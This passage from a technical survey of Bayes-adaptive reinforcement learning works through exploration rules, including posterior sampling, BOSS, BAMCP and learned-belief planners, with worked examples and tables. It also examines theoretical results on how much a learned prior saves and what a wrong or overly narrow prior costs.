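The ideal treats the agent's belief as part of the state. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, each state is a pair $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the agent's situation in the environment and $b$ is its posterior over possible MDPs. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call such a pair a hyper-state. To predict the result of an action, the agent averages over the MDPs it considers possible:

$$\bar r(s,a,b) = \int r_M(s,a)\, b(M)\, dM, \qquad \bar P(s' \mid s,a,b) = \int P(s' \mid s,a,M)\, b(M)\, dM.$$

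After the action, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$. Nothing in this larger problem is unknown, because the agent knows its own belief, how probable each observation is under that belief, and how each observation would change it. The problem is therefore an ordinary MDP again, with the value

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ \bar r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V^*(s',b') \Big].$$

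(If rewards also carry information, the sum runs over the possible rewards too.) A policy that achieves this value is Bayes-optimal.

The agent explores because the right side of the equation includes $b'$, its belief after acting. An action that brings little reward now may lead to a better-informed belief, from which the agent can get more reward later. The equation has no separate bonus for curiosity, so the agent seeks information only when it expects the later gain to make up for the reward it gives up now.

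For example, suppose a known route through a maze earns 1 point per episode, and there is also a door. In 20% of earlier mazes such a door led to 3 points per episode, and in the rest it led to nothing. The door is worth 0.6 points on average, so it is a bad choice for a single episode. But opening it once settles the matter for good. With $n$ episodes left and no discounting, an agent that tries the door now can expect

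$$0.2 \times 3n + 0.8\,(n-1) = 1.4n - 0.8$$

points, compared with $n$ for one that stays on the route. Trying the door loses 0.4 points if one episode is left, breaks even with two, and gains 3.2 points with ten.

The same reasoning can lead a Bayes-optimal agent to ignore a good option forever. If the maze never ends and $\gamma = 0.95$ per episode, the agent won't open the door when its prior gives the 3 points a probability below 2.4%. Its policy is best on average over the environments in the prior, but may be far from the best in a particular one. An overconfident prior therefore does more harm than a few bad first guesses.

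### Why agents rarely compute it

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that if any state can follow any other, the number of hyper-states to consider grows exponentially, reaching $|S|^t$ at step $t$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With five states, that is about 10 million after ten steps and 95 trillion after twenty.

In *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, Arumugam and Singh (2022) study a simpler case, in which the agent has a finite list of candidate MDPs and one of them is correct. They define the information horizon as the worst-case number of steps before the agent has no uncertainty left. From then on, the Bayes-optimal policy is the ordinary optimal policy for the identified MDP, so a planner only has to reason about beliefs up to that point. This suggests that a good learned prior could reduce both the computation and the experience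 an agent needs, by leaving it fewer possibilities to tell apart. But exact planning is still intractable, because the planner has to cover a huge number of possible beliefs.

The simplest approximation replaces $b'$ with $b$ in the equation. The result is the mean MDP, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes as a simple and effective alternative to full Bayesian planning. The agent solves an average environment, acts, updates its belief and solves again. When it plans, it doesn't account for what it could learn from its actions, so in the maze with the door, it compares 0.6 with 1 and stays on the route.

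One remedy is to add an artificial reward for trying unfamiliar actions. The Bayesian Exploration Bonus adds $\beta/(1+n)$ for an action, where $n$ counts both real visits and the imaginary ones in the prior. Planning then takes little computation, but someone has to choose $\beta$, and a count can't represent most of what a learned prior contains. For example, an agent that has never opened a particular door may still know from earlier mazes that there is never anything behind doors of that colour.

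### Rules that sample models

Posterior sampling avoids planning over beliefs by acting on one MDP drawn from the posterior, but it can explore inefficiently if the agent keeps each draw for too short or too long a time. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, give the example of a corridor with a reward at one end, where the agent starts in the middle and doesn't know which end has the reward. If it redraws at every step, it wanders at random and needs about 100 steps on average to reach an end that is ten steps away. Keeping each draw for a whole episode prevents this wandering but can also waste steps. If the agent starts one step from the left end of a long corridor, it should look there first, yet half of its draws send it all the way to the right.

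Under the 2007 rule, the number of draws controls how much the agent explores. With many draws, the agent in effect always acts on the most probable model.

An optimistic agent instead keeps the most attractive model. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012, originally from 2009) introduces an optimistic algorithm called BOSS, for "Best of Sampled Set". BOSS draws $K$ models and merges them into one MDP. In each state of the merged MDP, the agent chooses both an action and which of the $K$ models will determine the result, so four actions and five models give it 20 choices. The optimal policy for this MDP uses whichever model is most favourable in each state. The agent then follows this policy in the real environment, where it collects the reward if the optimism was justified and learns something if not. BOSS draws new models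 only when the agent has tried some action in some state $B$ times, which prevents the aimless wandering in the corridor.

Asmuth and colleagues prove that, with high probability, BOSS is close to optimal on all but a limited number of steps. The proof requires at least one of the sampled models to be at least as good as the true environment. The true environment is like a draw from the posterior, so it is unlikely to be better than nearly all the models there, and a large enough sample will probably include one at least as good. Their formula requires 59 models to guarantee this with 90% probability for a single state. Most of their experiments used five, so the theorem doesn't explain the results. It also assumes that the prior is correct. Asmuth and colleagues suggest learning more accurate priors through transfer, and they cite the 2007 method as closely related work.

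### A goal in one of five cells

The best exploration rule depends on what the agent can learn by following its best guess. Suppose a goal lies in one of five cells, and the agent has learned from earlier tasks that their probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. Checking a cell takes one episode, and the agent never checks the same cell twice.

| Rule | Average number of episodes to find the goal |
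|---|---|
| Random order (no use of the prior) | 3.0 |
| Posterior sampling | 2.42 |
| Most probable of five draws | 2.02 |
| Most probable cell first | 2.0 |

For the last rule, the average is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5 = 2.0$. No order does better, so this is the Bayes-optimal policy. Posterior sampling loses part of the prior's benefit because it starts with one of the less likely cells half the time and learns nothing extra by doing so. Optimism does no better, because if BOSS has drawn one model with the goal in the 50% cell and another with the goal in the 5% cell, the agent rates both cells equally, since each contains the goal in some sampled model.

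The 2007 rule should do well in this situation, which resembles the search for a hidden goal in Wilson and colleagues' larger mazes. Acting on the best guess also tests it. If the goal isn't in the guessed cell, the agent finds out immediately and moves on to the next guess.

An agent that ranks cells only by probability can start with the wrong one, because some cells may take longer to check than others. If the most probable cell took three episodes to check and the others one each, starting with the 20% cell would lower the average from 4.0 episodes to 3.9.

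### When the best guess teaches nothing

Acting on the most probable model fails badly when the action that looks best reveals nothing about the alternatives. In the maze with the door, for example, the door is worthless under the most probable model, so the agent takes the known route and gets the reward it expected. Its posterior doesn't change, so it repeats the choice forever, even though the door may be worth three times as much.

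The table compares the rules in this maze. Here, the agents that sample models do so before every episode, which is a simpler schedule than BOSS's own.

| Rule | Average total, 1 episode | 10 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable model | 1.00 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Most probable of five draws | 1.00 | 10.0 | 100.6 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.92 | 11.9 | 137.6 |
| Most attractive of five draws | 0.73 | 13.0 | 139.0 |
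| Bayes-optimal | 1.00 | 13.2 | 139.2 |

With five draws, the 2007 rule opens the door only if all five models contain the 3 points, which happens about once in 3,000 episodes. Posterior sampling opens it after five episodes on average. This delay loses little reward over 100 episodes, but posterior sampling doesn't account for the remaining time, so it still opens the door 20% of the time when only one episode is left. The optimistic agent opens it 67% of the time in that case. Here that mistake loses at most one point, but the loss could be arbitrarily large if the door led to something worse than nothing.

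A learned prior doesn't make any one exploration rule best. The 2007 agent would also gather almost no data about doors for its prior, just as it gathers little about coloured squares it avoids.

All the sampling rules also ignore some actions. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of ten cells, and reading a map that shows its location takes one episode. A Bayes-optimal agent reads the map and reaches the goal in two episodes. An agent that samples models never reads it, because each model already specifies the goal's location and makes the map look useless. It searches cell by cell and needs 5.5 episodes on average. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note more generally that an agent planning with one sampled model can't deliberately choose an action that only provides information.

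### How much a strong prior reduces the need to explore

Asmuth and colleagues' tests on a standard five-state chain show how the prior and the exploration rule interact. One action moves the agent along the chain and earns 10 points per step in the last state. The other returns it to the start and earns 2 points. With probability 0.2, the two actions swap their effects. The table gives the average total reward over the first 1,000 steps, for which the best policy scores 3,677. BEETLE plans over beliefs, and the agent in the first row solves the mean MDP.

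| Rule | One slip probability for everything | One for each action | Unrelated probabilities everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean MDP | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| BOSS, five models | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |
| BEETLE | 3,650 | 3,648 | 1,754 |

When the prior contains a single slip probability, every step gives evidence about it, and the mean-MDP agent, which never plans to explore, does as well as the others. When each action has its own slip probability, taking the second action gives no evidence about the first action's probability, and the mean-MDP agent falls 11% behind. With the weakest prior, BEETLE does worst because there are too many possible beliefs for it to plan over, while posterior sampling scored 3,158, slightly more than BOSS.

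Changing the prior lowered BOSS's score by about 650 points, while the largest gap between BOSS and the mean MDP under the same prior was about 400. These results come from only one small problem, but they suggest that a well-structured prior often helps more than a sophisticated exploration rule. They also suggest that exploration still matters when the prior leaves something uncertain that ordinary behaviour won't reveal.

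### Searching a tree of possible futures

BEETLE computes its policy in advance, for any belief the agent might come to hold. It takes less work to plan only from the belief the agent has now. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, do this with an algorithm called BAMCP (Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning). Before each real step, the agent simulates many possible futures and stores them in a tree whose branches are sequences of actions and outcomes. One simulation works as follows:

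1. Draw one MDP from the current posterior.
2. Simulate actions in that MDP, starting from the present state. At each point in the tree, choose the action with the highest $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / N_a}$, where $Q$ is the action's average return so far, $N$ counts visits to this point and $N_a$ counts how often the search has tried the action there.
3. On reaching a point that isn't in the tree, add it, and estimate the rest of the return with a quick default policy.
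4. Use the total return to update $Q$ for every action along the path.

When the time is up, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q$ at the root of the tree. The second term in step 2 favours actions that the search has rarely tried, but the agent uses it only in the simulations, not as a bonus in the real environment.

The agent can plan over changing beliefs without applying Bayes' rule inside the tree, because the simulations that reach each point already follow the posterior there. In the example with five cells, suppose 1,000 simulations all begin by checking the first cell. In about 500 of them, the sampled MDP has the goal there. The other 500 or so continue, and their goals lie in the remaining cells in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which match the posterior after a failed check. Updating at every point in the tree would take a lot of computation for a rich prior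 such as a mixture of classes. BAMCP also generates only the parts of each sampled MDP that the simulation visits, which made it 35 times faster in one maze.

Guez and colleagues prove that the algorithm's estimates converge to the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows. Convergence is slow when two actions are almost equally good. In one of their tests, a safe option always paid 0.5, while an uncertain option had a payoff rate of 0.47, estimated from its past payoffs. With $\gamma = 0.95$, trying the uncertain option is still optimal because its true rate might be higher. But the two choices are worth 10.088 and 10.084, so a planner that picks the safe option loses very little.

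BAMCP had the highest average score on all four standard problems in the experiments. In a nine-state environment, it barely beat the exploration bonus (388 against 386). In a 264-state maze with flags to collect, it scored 965 over 20,000 steps, while an older method that estimates the value of information scored 818, an improved version of BOSS 671, and the exploration bonus 185. Planning ahead seems to matter most where rewards are far away. BOSS got worse with more sampled models because it became too optimistic. Asmuth and colleagues had found that it improved on a small chain when they increased the number of models from one to ten, so the right amount of optimism evidently depends on the problem.

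*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) adapts BAMCP to tasks that depend on the order of events, such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C". The planner tracks its progress through the task along with its belief about the environment, and it abandons any simulated future in which success has become impossible. The planner satisfied the specifications more reliably than ordinary BAMCP and needed less experience than model-free methods. The agent could also use its model to avoid violations while still learning.

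### Exploring for the benefit of later tasks

The 2007 agent plans within one task at a time, so it never gives up reward in one task to learn about a class it will meet again in a later one. In their 2014 paper, Guez and colleagues combined BAMCP with a Dirichlet-process mixture and treated a sequence of small tasks as one long MDP. The planner therefore accounts for what the agent would learn about the classes and about the concentration parameter $\alpha$.

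In a synthetic test of BAMCP, each task had three options, whose rewards could be 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10. Three visible cues hinted at the task's class. An untried option was worth −0.8 on average, and the agent could skip any task for a reward of 0, so a planner that uses only the posterior mean would never try anything and would earn 0. BAMCP explored when $\alpha$ was small, because the same few classes kept returning and the agent could reuse what it learned. As $\alpha$ grew, it skipped more tasks, since it would rarely see the same class again. Its return was positive when the tasks had enough in common and about zero otherwise.

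Posterior sampling did poorly throughout, and did worst when there were many classes. If every task belongs to a new class, the agent gains nothing from exploring. But a random draw from the prior makes at least one of the three options look profitable 78% of the time, so the agent keeps trying options and losing. When Guez and colleagues hid the value of $\alpha$, BAMCP became more cautious and earned only modestly less.

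They also tested the method on data that the model hadn't generated. The agent saw descriptions of real mushrooms one at a time and chose whether to eat each one. It gained 5 points for eating an edible mushroom and lost 15 for eating a poisonous one, so eating was worth the immediate risk only if the mushroom was at least 75% likely to be edible. About 52% of the mushrooms were edible. BAMCP achieved a positive return even when it started without any examples. Posterior sampling with the same model didn't match BAMCP, even when both methods started with up to 15 labelled mushrooms.

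This is good evidence that a mixture of classes and planning over beliefs work well together, but the conditions favoured caution. The tasks were tiny, mistakes were heavily penalised, and a discount factor of 0.96 or 0.97 made early losses count heavily. Posterior sampling has strong guarantees over long periods, when a few early mistakes hardly matter. The planner ran 60,000 simulations per step in the synthetic test, and Guez and colleagues do not settle which problems justify this much computation.

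### Planning with a learned belief

BAMCP needs a prior that it can sample from and a way to compute the posterior. Neither is available when the agent knows the task distribution only through examples and observes images or other complex data. VariBAD and related methods instead train a network to summarise the agent's history as an approximate belief. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) added a planner to this approach, but the planner keeps the belief fixed, so it can't account for the value of what the agent would learn.

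De Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, let the belief change during planning. A recurrent network reads the history and outputs a Gaussian distribution over 32 hidden numbers that represent the task. The planner, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, starts with several copies of the present state and belief, known as particles. At each simulated step, every particle does the following:

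1. It draws an action from a policy network.
2. It uses learned models to predict the reward and the next state.
3. It updates its own belief as if the prediction had really happened.

The planner then weights each particle based on its reward and predicted future value, correcting for errors in the approximate belief. From time to time, it replaces low-weight particles with copies of better ones. The first actions of the surviving particles form an improved policy, which the agent uses for its next real step. Training moves the policy network toward this improved policy and teaches the belief network to predict the states and rewards the agent has observed.

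De Vries and colleagues tried this on two small problems. In a grid with a hidden goal, the agent had six episodes of ten steps each before the goal moved. It did significantly better when its planning budget rose from 8 particles and one step of lookahead to 32 particles and four steps. Both numbers rose together, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped. In the other problem, the agent had 20 attempts to find a high value of an unknown function. It did slightly worse with more particles, possibly because the noise from using few particles had helped it explore.

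Performance levelled off quickly on both problems, then declined slightly as training continued. The only competitor, a recurrent network trained without a planner, failed to learn, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning may have been the cause. They also call the experiments preliminary. The grid results show that planning over a learned belief can work and can improve with more computation. But the experiments did not compare the agent with posterior sampling or with BAMCP using the true prior, so we can't tell how close it came to the Bayes-optimal policy or whether a simpler rule would have done as well.

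## How much experience does a learned prior save, and what happens when it is wrong?

In the coloured mazes, a learned prior cut the experience needed for a good policy by a factor of at least 25. This experiment alone can't show how the saving depends on the number of kinds of environment, how similar they are, or how many tasks the agent has seen. Several theorems address these questions, but their assumptions often exclude the tasks where a prior would help most.

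### Recognising one of a few known environments

Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple case in which every task is one of $C$ distinct MDPs. The agent doesn't know at first what the MDPs are like, and it is never told which one it is in. They count the agent's mistakes, meaning the steps at which the value of its policy is more than $\epsilon$ below the optimal value.

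Their agent works in two phases. In the first, it learns each task from scratch with E³, an older algorithm that seeks out actions it has rarely tried. It then groups tasks whose estimated rewards and transitions are nearly the same, and pools the data in each group. In the second phase, it starts every task with the resulting models as candidates. It continually compares their prediction errors and drops a candidate once another has clearly predicted better. When only one remains, the agent can use all the data from earlier tasks of that kind, and often doesn't need to explore further.

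The analysis makes five assumptions:

1. Tasks are independent draws, and each kind has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$.
2. The agent knows an upper limit on the number of kinds.
3. Any two kinds differ by more than a known gap $\Gamma$ in the result of at least one action in one state.
4. The agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, and it knows $D$.
5. Every task lasts long enough for the agent to try every action in every state about $1/\Gamma^2$ times.

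Mistakes happen because the agent still has actions to learn about, so the proof limits how often it visits them. Without transfer, the limit for one task is roughly

$$\frac{N\,SA\,V^2}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $N$ is the largest number of possible next states and $V$ is the largest possible value. In the second phase, it is roughly

$$\frac{N\,C\,V^2}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{D\,C^2}{\Gamma^2}.$$

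(Both formulas omit constants and logarithms. The number of mistakes is larger by a factor of $V/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ in each case.)

In the first term, the number of kinds replaces the number of state-action pairs, which makes the term 225 times smaller for four kinds of maze on a 15-by-15 map. The second term is the experience needed to identify which kind of maze this is. There are about $C^2$ pairs of kinds to tell apart, and each pair takes about $1/\Gamma^2$ observations at a place that may be $D$ steps away. If the kinds are half as different, this term is four times as large.

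The first phase has to include every kind of task at least once, which takes about $\ln(C/\delta)/p_{\min}$ tasks for a failure probability of $\delta$. With three equally common kinds and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 13 tasks. If the rarest of the three made up only 1% of tasks, it would be 410, and the agent would gain nothing from transfer until then. The fifth assumption is also restrictive because it excludes short tasks, such as making recommendations to a website visitor who leaves after ten, where an agent has the least time to learn without a prior.

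Brunskill and Li also prove that their agent avoids negative transfer, in the sense that its worst-case guarantee in any task is as good as that of E³ alone, apart from logarithmic factors. But this guarantee requires the true environment to be on the list. The comparison always leaves at least one candidate, so in a new kind of environment the agent would end up using the least bad of the old models.

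Brunskill and Li compared their two-phase agent with a simplified version of the 2007 method on a 5-by-5 grid. The agents faced 150 tasks of 3,000 steps each. The tasks were of three kinds, each with the best reward in a different corner. The 2007 method did well from the first task, because it acts on its best guess, but it hardly improved afterwards. The two-phase agent did worse during its first 13 tasks and better from then on, and it earned significantly more in total. Brunskill and Li found that the classes the 2007 method had learned were blends of the true MDPs. They suspect that the 2007 agent stopped exploring once it found a good state, so it had poor data about the rest of the grid.

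This is the most direct evidence that acting on the best guess can damage the learned prior itself. But it comes from one small problem, with tasks of 3,000 steps on 25 squares, so the agent has plenty of time to make up the reward it loses by exploring.

### How close is the prior to the truth?

A prior doesn't have to contain the exact environment to be useful. Fu and colleagues, whose neural method handles continuous states, also analysed a version for finite MDPs in which a learned prior is only approximately right. They measure its quality by the prior-mass radius,

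$$d_\pi = \inf\big\{\, d : d \ge -\ln \pi(\text{models within distance } d \text{ of the truth}) \,\big\},$$

where $\pi$ is the prior. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of log-probability per observation that a model loses compared with the true one. To find the radius, start at the true model and move outwards until the prior probability within distance $d$ is at least $e^{-d}$. If 5% of the probability lies within a distance of 3, the radius is at most 3, because $-\ln 0.05$ is just under 3. If 90% lies within 0.11, it is at most 0.11.

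Fu and colleagues then apply the proof for BOSS, the optimistic algorithm that merges several sampled models. If the posterior converges to the truth as data accumulate, the agent is nearly optimal, with high probability, on all but about

$$\frac{S^2A^2\, d_\pi}{\delta\,\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}$$

steps of a new task. Halving the radius therefore halves the bound.

However, the result applies only to priors that are already almost perfect. It depends on a lemma about how many observations of one action the agent needs. That number has $\epsilon^2\delta - d_\pi$ in its denominator, so the lemma is meaningless unless the radius $d_\pi$ is smaller than $\epsilon^2\delta$. With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, $d_\pi$ has to be below 0.001, so the prior must put at least 99.9% of its probability on models that are almost indistinguishable from the truth. The final bound leaves this condition out. We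 can reasonably conclude that an agent with a better prior needs less data, but we can't use the formula to work out how much data a realistic prior saves.

An intermediate step in the proof is more informative. After $n$ observations, the prior's contribution to the error is at most

$$d - \frac{1}{n}\ln \pi(\text{models within distance } d)$$

for any $d$. If the prior gives the exact truth a probability of 1%, we can set $d = 0$ and get $4.6/n$. A poor prior is thus a fixed handicap, which matters less and less as data come in.

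In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent flips a fair coin until its posterior puts, on average, at least 70% probability on values within 0.1 of the true chance of heads. Its prior is equivalent to ten imaginary flips. If five of these were heads, the agent needs 40 real flips. If three were heads, it needs 49, and if none were, it needs 78. An agent with almost no prior would need a little over 50. Compared with that agent, the accurate prior saves about a dozen flips, and the worst one adds about 25.

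### Learning a prior over the best values

*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* gives results for a prior that the agent has to estimate, in an agent that explores by posterior sampling. There are $K$ tasks, each with $N$ episodes of $H$ steps. In task $k$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and acting optimally afterwards, is a weighted sum of known features:

$$Q^*_h(s,a) = \Phi_h(s,a)\,\theta_h^{(k)}, \qquad \theta_h^{(k)} \sim \mathcal N(\theta_h^*, \Sigma_h^*).$$

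The agent has to learn the shared mean $\theta_h^*$ and, in the harder version, the covariance $\Sigma_h^*$. Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh used a similar model for the values of the agent's current policy, but the prior here describes the best policy, so it doesn't change as the agent improves.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. In the first tasks, explore by posterior sampling with a vague prior.
2. For each finished task, estimate the weights by least squares, working backwards from the last step of an episode because each value depends on the next one.
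3. Average these estimates over all finished tasks to get the prior mean.
4. In a new task, use the vague prior until there is enough data for a least-squares estimate, then switch to the learned prior.
5. Before each episode, draw weights from the posterior, and in every state take the action with the highest value under that draw.

If the covariance is unknown, the agent estimates it from how much the weights vary between tasks. Some of that variation is estimation error, so the agent subtracts the error's share. It then adds a small amount $w$ to the variance of every weight, a step called widening.

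Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a benchmark. Here the benchmark is an agent that runs the same algorithm with the true prior, and the loss compared with it is the meta-regret. While tasks are few, the bound on total meta-regret is about $H^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{AN}\,K$, which grows in proportion to the number of tasks. After enough tasks, a better bound takes over:

| Covariance of the prior | Tasks before the bound improves | Total meta-regret after that |
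|---|---|---|
| Known | about $H^2$ | about $H^4S^{3/2}\sqrt{ANK}$ |
| Unknown | about $N^2H^2$ | about $H^4S^{3/2}\sqrt{AN^3K}$ |

In both cases the total loss grows with $\sqrt K$, so the average loss per task falls as $1/\sqrt K$ and halves when the number of tasks quadruples. The thresholds are the numbers of tasks at which the old and new bounds cross. With 5 steps per episode and 200 episodes per task, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the threshold is 25 tasks if the covariance is known and a million if it isn't.

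The theorems assume that the features are bounded and can represent the best values exactly, and that the weights vary between tasks in every direction. The claim that step 4 needs only a short warm-up also requires every observation to be informative about all the weights at once. This is impossible with more than one weight, because one observation reveals only one combination of them. The proof would need a weaker condition, for example that the agent's first few episodes cover all the features.

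A more basic limitation is that a small meta-regret doesn't imply a large benefit from transfer. The regret bound for the benchmark agent, which knows the true prior, is of the same order as the bound for an agent with no prior. The theorems therefore show that a learned prior becomes almost as good as the true one, but they don't show that knowing the true prior reduces regret much.

How much experience a learned prior saves depends on what the prior contains. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, showed this for bandits, environments with a single state and several actions. For any correct prior, the average regret of posterior sampling over $n$ steps with $K$ actions is at most $14\sqrt{nK}$, and for some priors no algorithm can keep it below $\sqrt{nK}/20$. But if the agent knows the best action's mean reward and a minimum gap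 between it and the others, its regret stays below a constant however long the task lasts, because it can tell when it has found the best action and stop looking. If earlier tasks can supply these two facts, the savings can grow without limit as the new task gets longer.

The simulations in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* provide better evidence of a benefit. Each task was a customer to whom the agent recommended five of ten products in each of 200 episodes, and whether the customer liked a product depended on what had been recommended before it. The features couldn't represent the best values exactly, and the weights weren't exactly Gaussian. Even so, the version that learns the covariance had almost no further meta-regret after a brief exploration phase. Without a learned prior, regret was 32% higher. (The paper gives this figure for 200 customers, although its listed settings have 100.) An agent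 that learned a prior but ignored the effect of each recommendation on later ones did well at first but then fell behind the agent with no prior.

The benefit appeared after at most a few hundred customers, although the theoretical threshold was a million. The learned prior even did slightly better than the benchmark, which was possible because the benchmark's "true" prior was itself a Gaussian approximation that the experimenters fitted by least squares.

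### How much does a wrong prior cost?

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give a general limit on the damage. They measure the error in a prior by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong prior and the true one give to any event. If the priors differ only in that one gives a door a 50% chance of being good and the other gives it 49%, the total variation is 0.01. For posterior sampling in a bandit task of $H$ steps, where the mean rewards of the actions lie within a range of $B$,

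$$\text{expected loss from the wrong prior} \;\le\; 2H^2 \times \text{total variation} \times B.$$

The proof compares two agents, one with the correct prior and one with the wrong prior. If the total variation distance between the priors is $\varepsilon$, then at any given step the agents' posteriors differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. The chance that they choose differently at some point in the task is therefore at most $2H\varepsilon$. Once their choices differ, the agent with the wrong prior can lose up to $B$ on each of $H$ steps. The argument does not depend on the shape of the prior or the number of actions, and it applies almost unchanged to environments with many states, including hidden ones.

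With ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 points out of 10. With 100 steps, the bound is 200 points out of 100, which is uninformative. The bound doesn't account for the fact that, in a long enough task, the data correct any prior that gives the truth some probability. But when the total variation $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/H$, the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about $H^2\varepsilon/2$, in tasks with many more actions than steps.

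The bound also grows with the number of models the agent samples for each decision. An agent that samples five models and takes the action that looks best in any of them, much as BOSS does, has a bound five times as large as an agent that samples one. In the worst cases its losses grow this way too, because an optimistic agent is more likely to act on an unlikely model that only the wrong prior includes.

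To keep the guaranteed loss below one point in ten steps, the total variation has to be below 0.005. For a single Gaussian quantity with a known spread, that means estimating its mean to within about 1/80 of a standard deviation, which takes about 6,400 tasks. A full guarantee requires more tasks, because the agent has to learn about all its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the number of tasks needed grows at most with the square of the number of actions if the covariance is known, and with the fourth power if it isn't. For six actions, the two powers differ by a factor of 36.

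Learning the prior's covariance as well as its mean can be worth the exploration it requires. In one simulation, there were six actions in two groups of three, with similar rewards within each group, and each task lasted only ten steps. Agents that learned a prior soon did better than one with a fixed wrong prior. But an agent that learned only the mean levelled off well below an agent given the true prior, because it didn't use the reward from one action to update its estimates for the other two in the group. An agent that also learned the covariance did nearly as well as the one given the true prior, after exploring for 5,000 tasks.

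### Too narrow after too few tasks

The most likely error in a prior learned from a handful of tasks is that it is too narrow. If an agent estimates the variance between tasks from four of them, the estimate is less than half the true variance about one time in three, even if the agent measures each task perfectly. The table shows how such errors affect the average squared error of the agent's estimate in a new task. The true variance between tasks is 0.1, the noise in one observation has variance 1, and the prior mean is correct.

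| Variance in the agent's prior | After 5 observations | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.0091 |
| 0.01 (too narrow) | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| 0.06 (too narrow, then widened by 0.05) | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.0094 |
| 0.15 (correct, then widened by 0.05) | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.0092 |
| 1 (too wide) | 0.142 | 0.046 | 0.0098 |

A prior that is too wide does more harm at the start, but the harm soon fades. A prior that is too narrow still triples the error after 100 observations. Widening the prior by 0.05 removes almost all of this loss, and raises the error by only a few per cent when the original estimate was right. This table, like the one for the red squares, assumes that the agent keeps collecting observations whatever it believes, so it understates the benefit of widening.

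Widening has a second use in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*. When the algorithm subtracts the estimation error, the remaining variance can be zero or negative, which is invalid for a prior. Adding $w$ can make it positive.

The designer has to choose $w$, which is difficult because the algorithm adds the same amount to every weight, and the effect of that amount depends on the scale of the features. Full Bayesian inference does the widening automatically, as the Student t prior did for the red squares. But neither method is enough if the new environment is of an entirely different kind.

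### Does the option of a new class protect the agent?

Wilson and colleagues' agent can fall back on the base distribution $G_0$ in an unfamiliar environment, because their model assigns some probability to a new class. They claim that the agent then does no worse than if it had started with $G_0$ alone.

For predictions, this is almost true. After $k$ tasks, the new class has a prior probability of $\alpha/(k+\alpha)$, so the mixture gives any data at least that fraction of their probability under $G_0$. Compared with predicting from $G_0$ alone, the mixture therefore loses at most $\ln((k+\alpha)/\alpha)$ in total log-probability, however long the task lasts. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound is 2.8 nats after 16 tasks and 4.6 after 100. A long history in one class therefore only slightly delays the agent's recognition of another.

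*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) shows that if $p_t$ is the posterior probability of the true model after $t$ steps, the expected value of $1/p_t$ stays at its initial value, whatever the agent does. The chance that misleading data ever push the true model below a tenth of its prior probability is therefore at most 10%.

But the claim fails for rewards, because the agent's beliefs determine which data it collects. Liu and Li consider two actions and two possible models, and give the true model a prior probability of $p$. When $p$ is small, the worst-case regret of posterior sampling over $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt{T/p}$. The upper bound requires that no single observation be much more likely under one model than under the other. In their worst case, one action has the same average reward under both models, and the other is slightly better under the true model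 and slightly worse under the false one. An agent that believes the false model takes the first action, so it learns nothing about which model is true.

An old class can be the false model. After $k$ tasks, the mixture divides the probability of anything found only in $G_0$ by $(k+\alpha)/\alpha$, which multiplies the worst-case regret by the square root of that factor compared with starting from $G_0$. With $\alpha = 1$, the regret is about four times as large after 16 tasks and ten times as large after 100.

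Individual tasks can be worse still. Suppose $G_0$ gives the door from the earlier example the same 20% chance of being worth 3 points per episode instead of 1. The agent has seen 100 mazes, all of one class, in which such doors led nowhere. It then enters a maze of a new class, where the door is good but nothing else looks unusual. Posterior sampling with $G_0$ alone opens the door in the fifth episode on average, after losing 8 points. The learned prior gives the door a 0.2% chance of being good, so the agent opens it in about the 505th episode, after losing about 1,000 points.

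The 2007 agent rarely opens the door even when the door has a 20% chance of being good, so it would do badly here with either prior.

The learned prior can still be a good bet on average. If new kinds turn up with probability $p$, they add only about $p\sqrt{T/p} = \sqrt{pT}$ to the worst-case regret of an average task, and this shrinks as they get rarer. The agent accepts large losses in a few strange environments in return for savings in the many familiar ones. That trade becomes a bad one if new kinds are more common than $\alpha$ implies.

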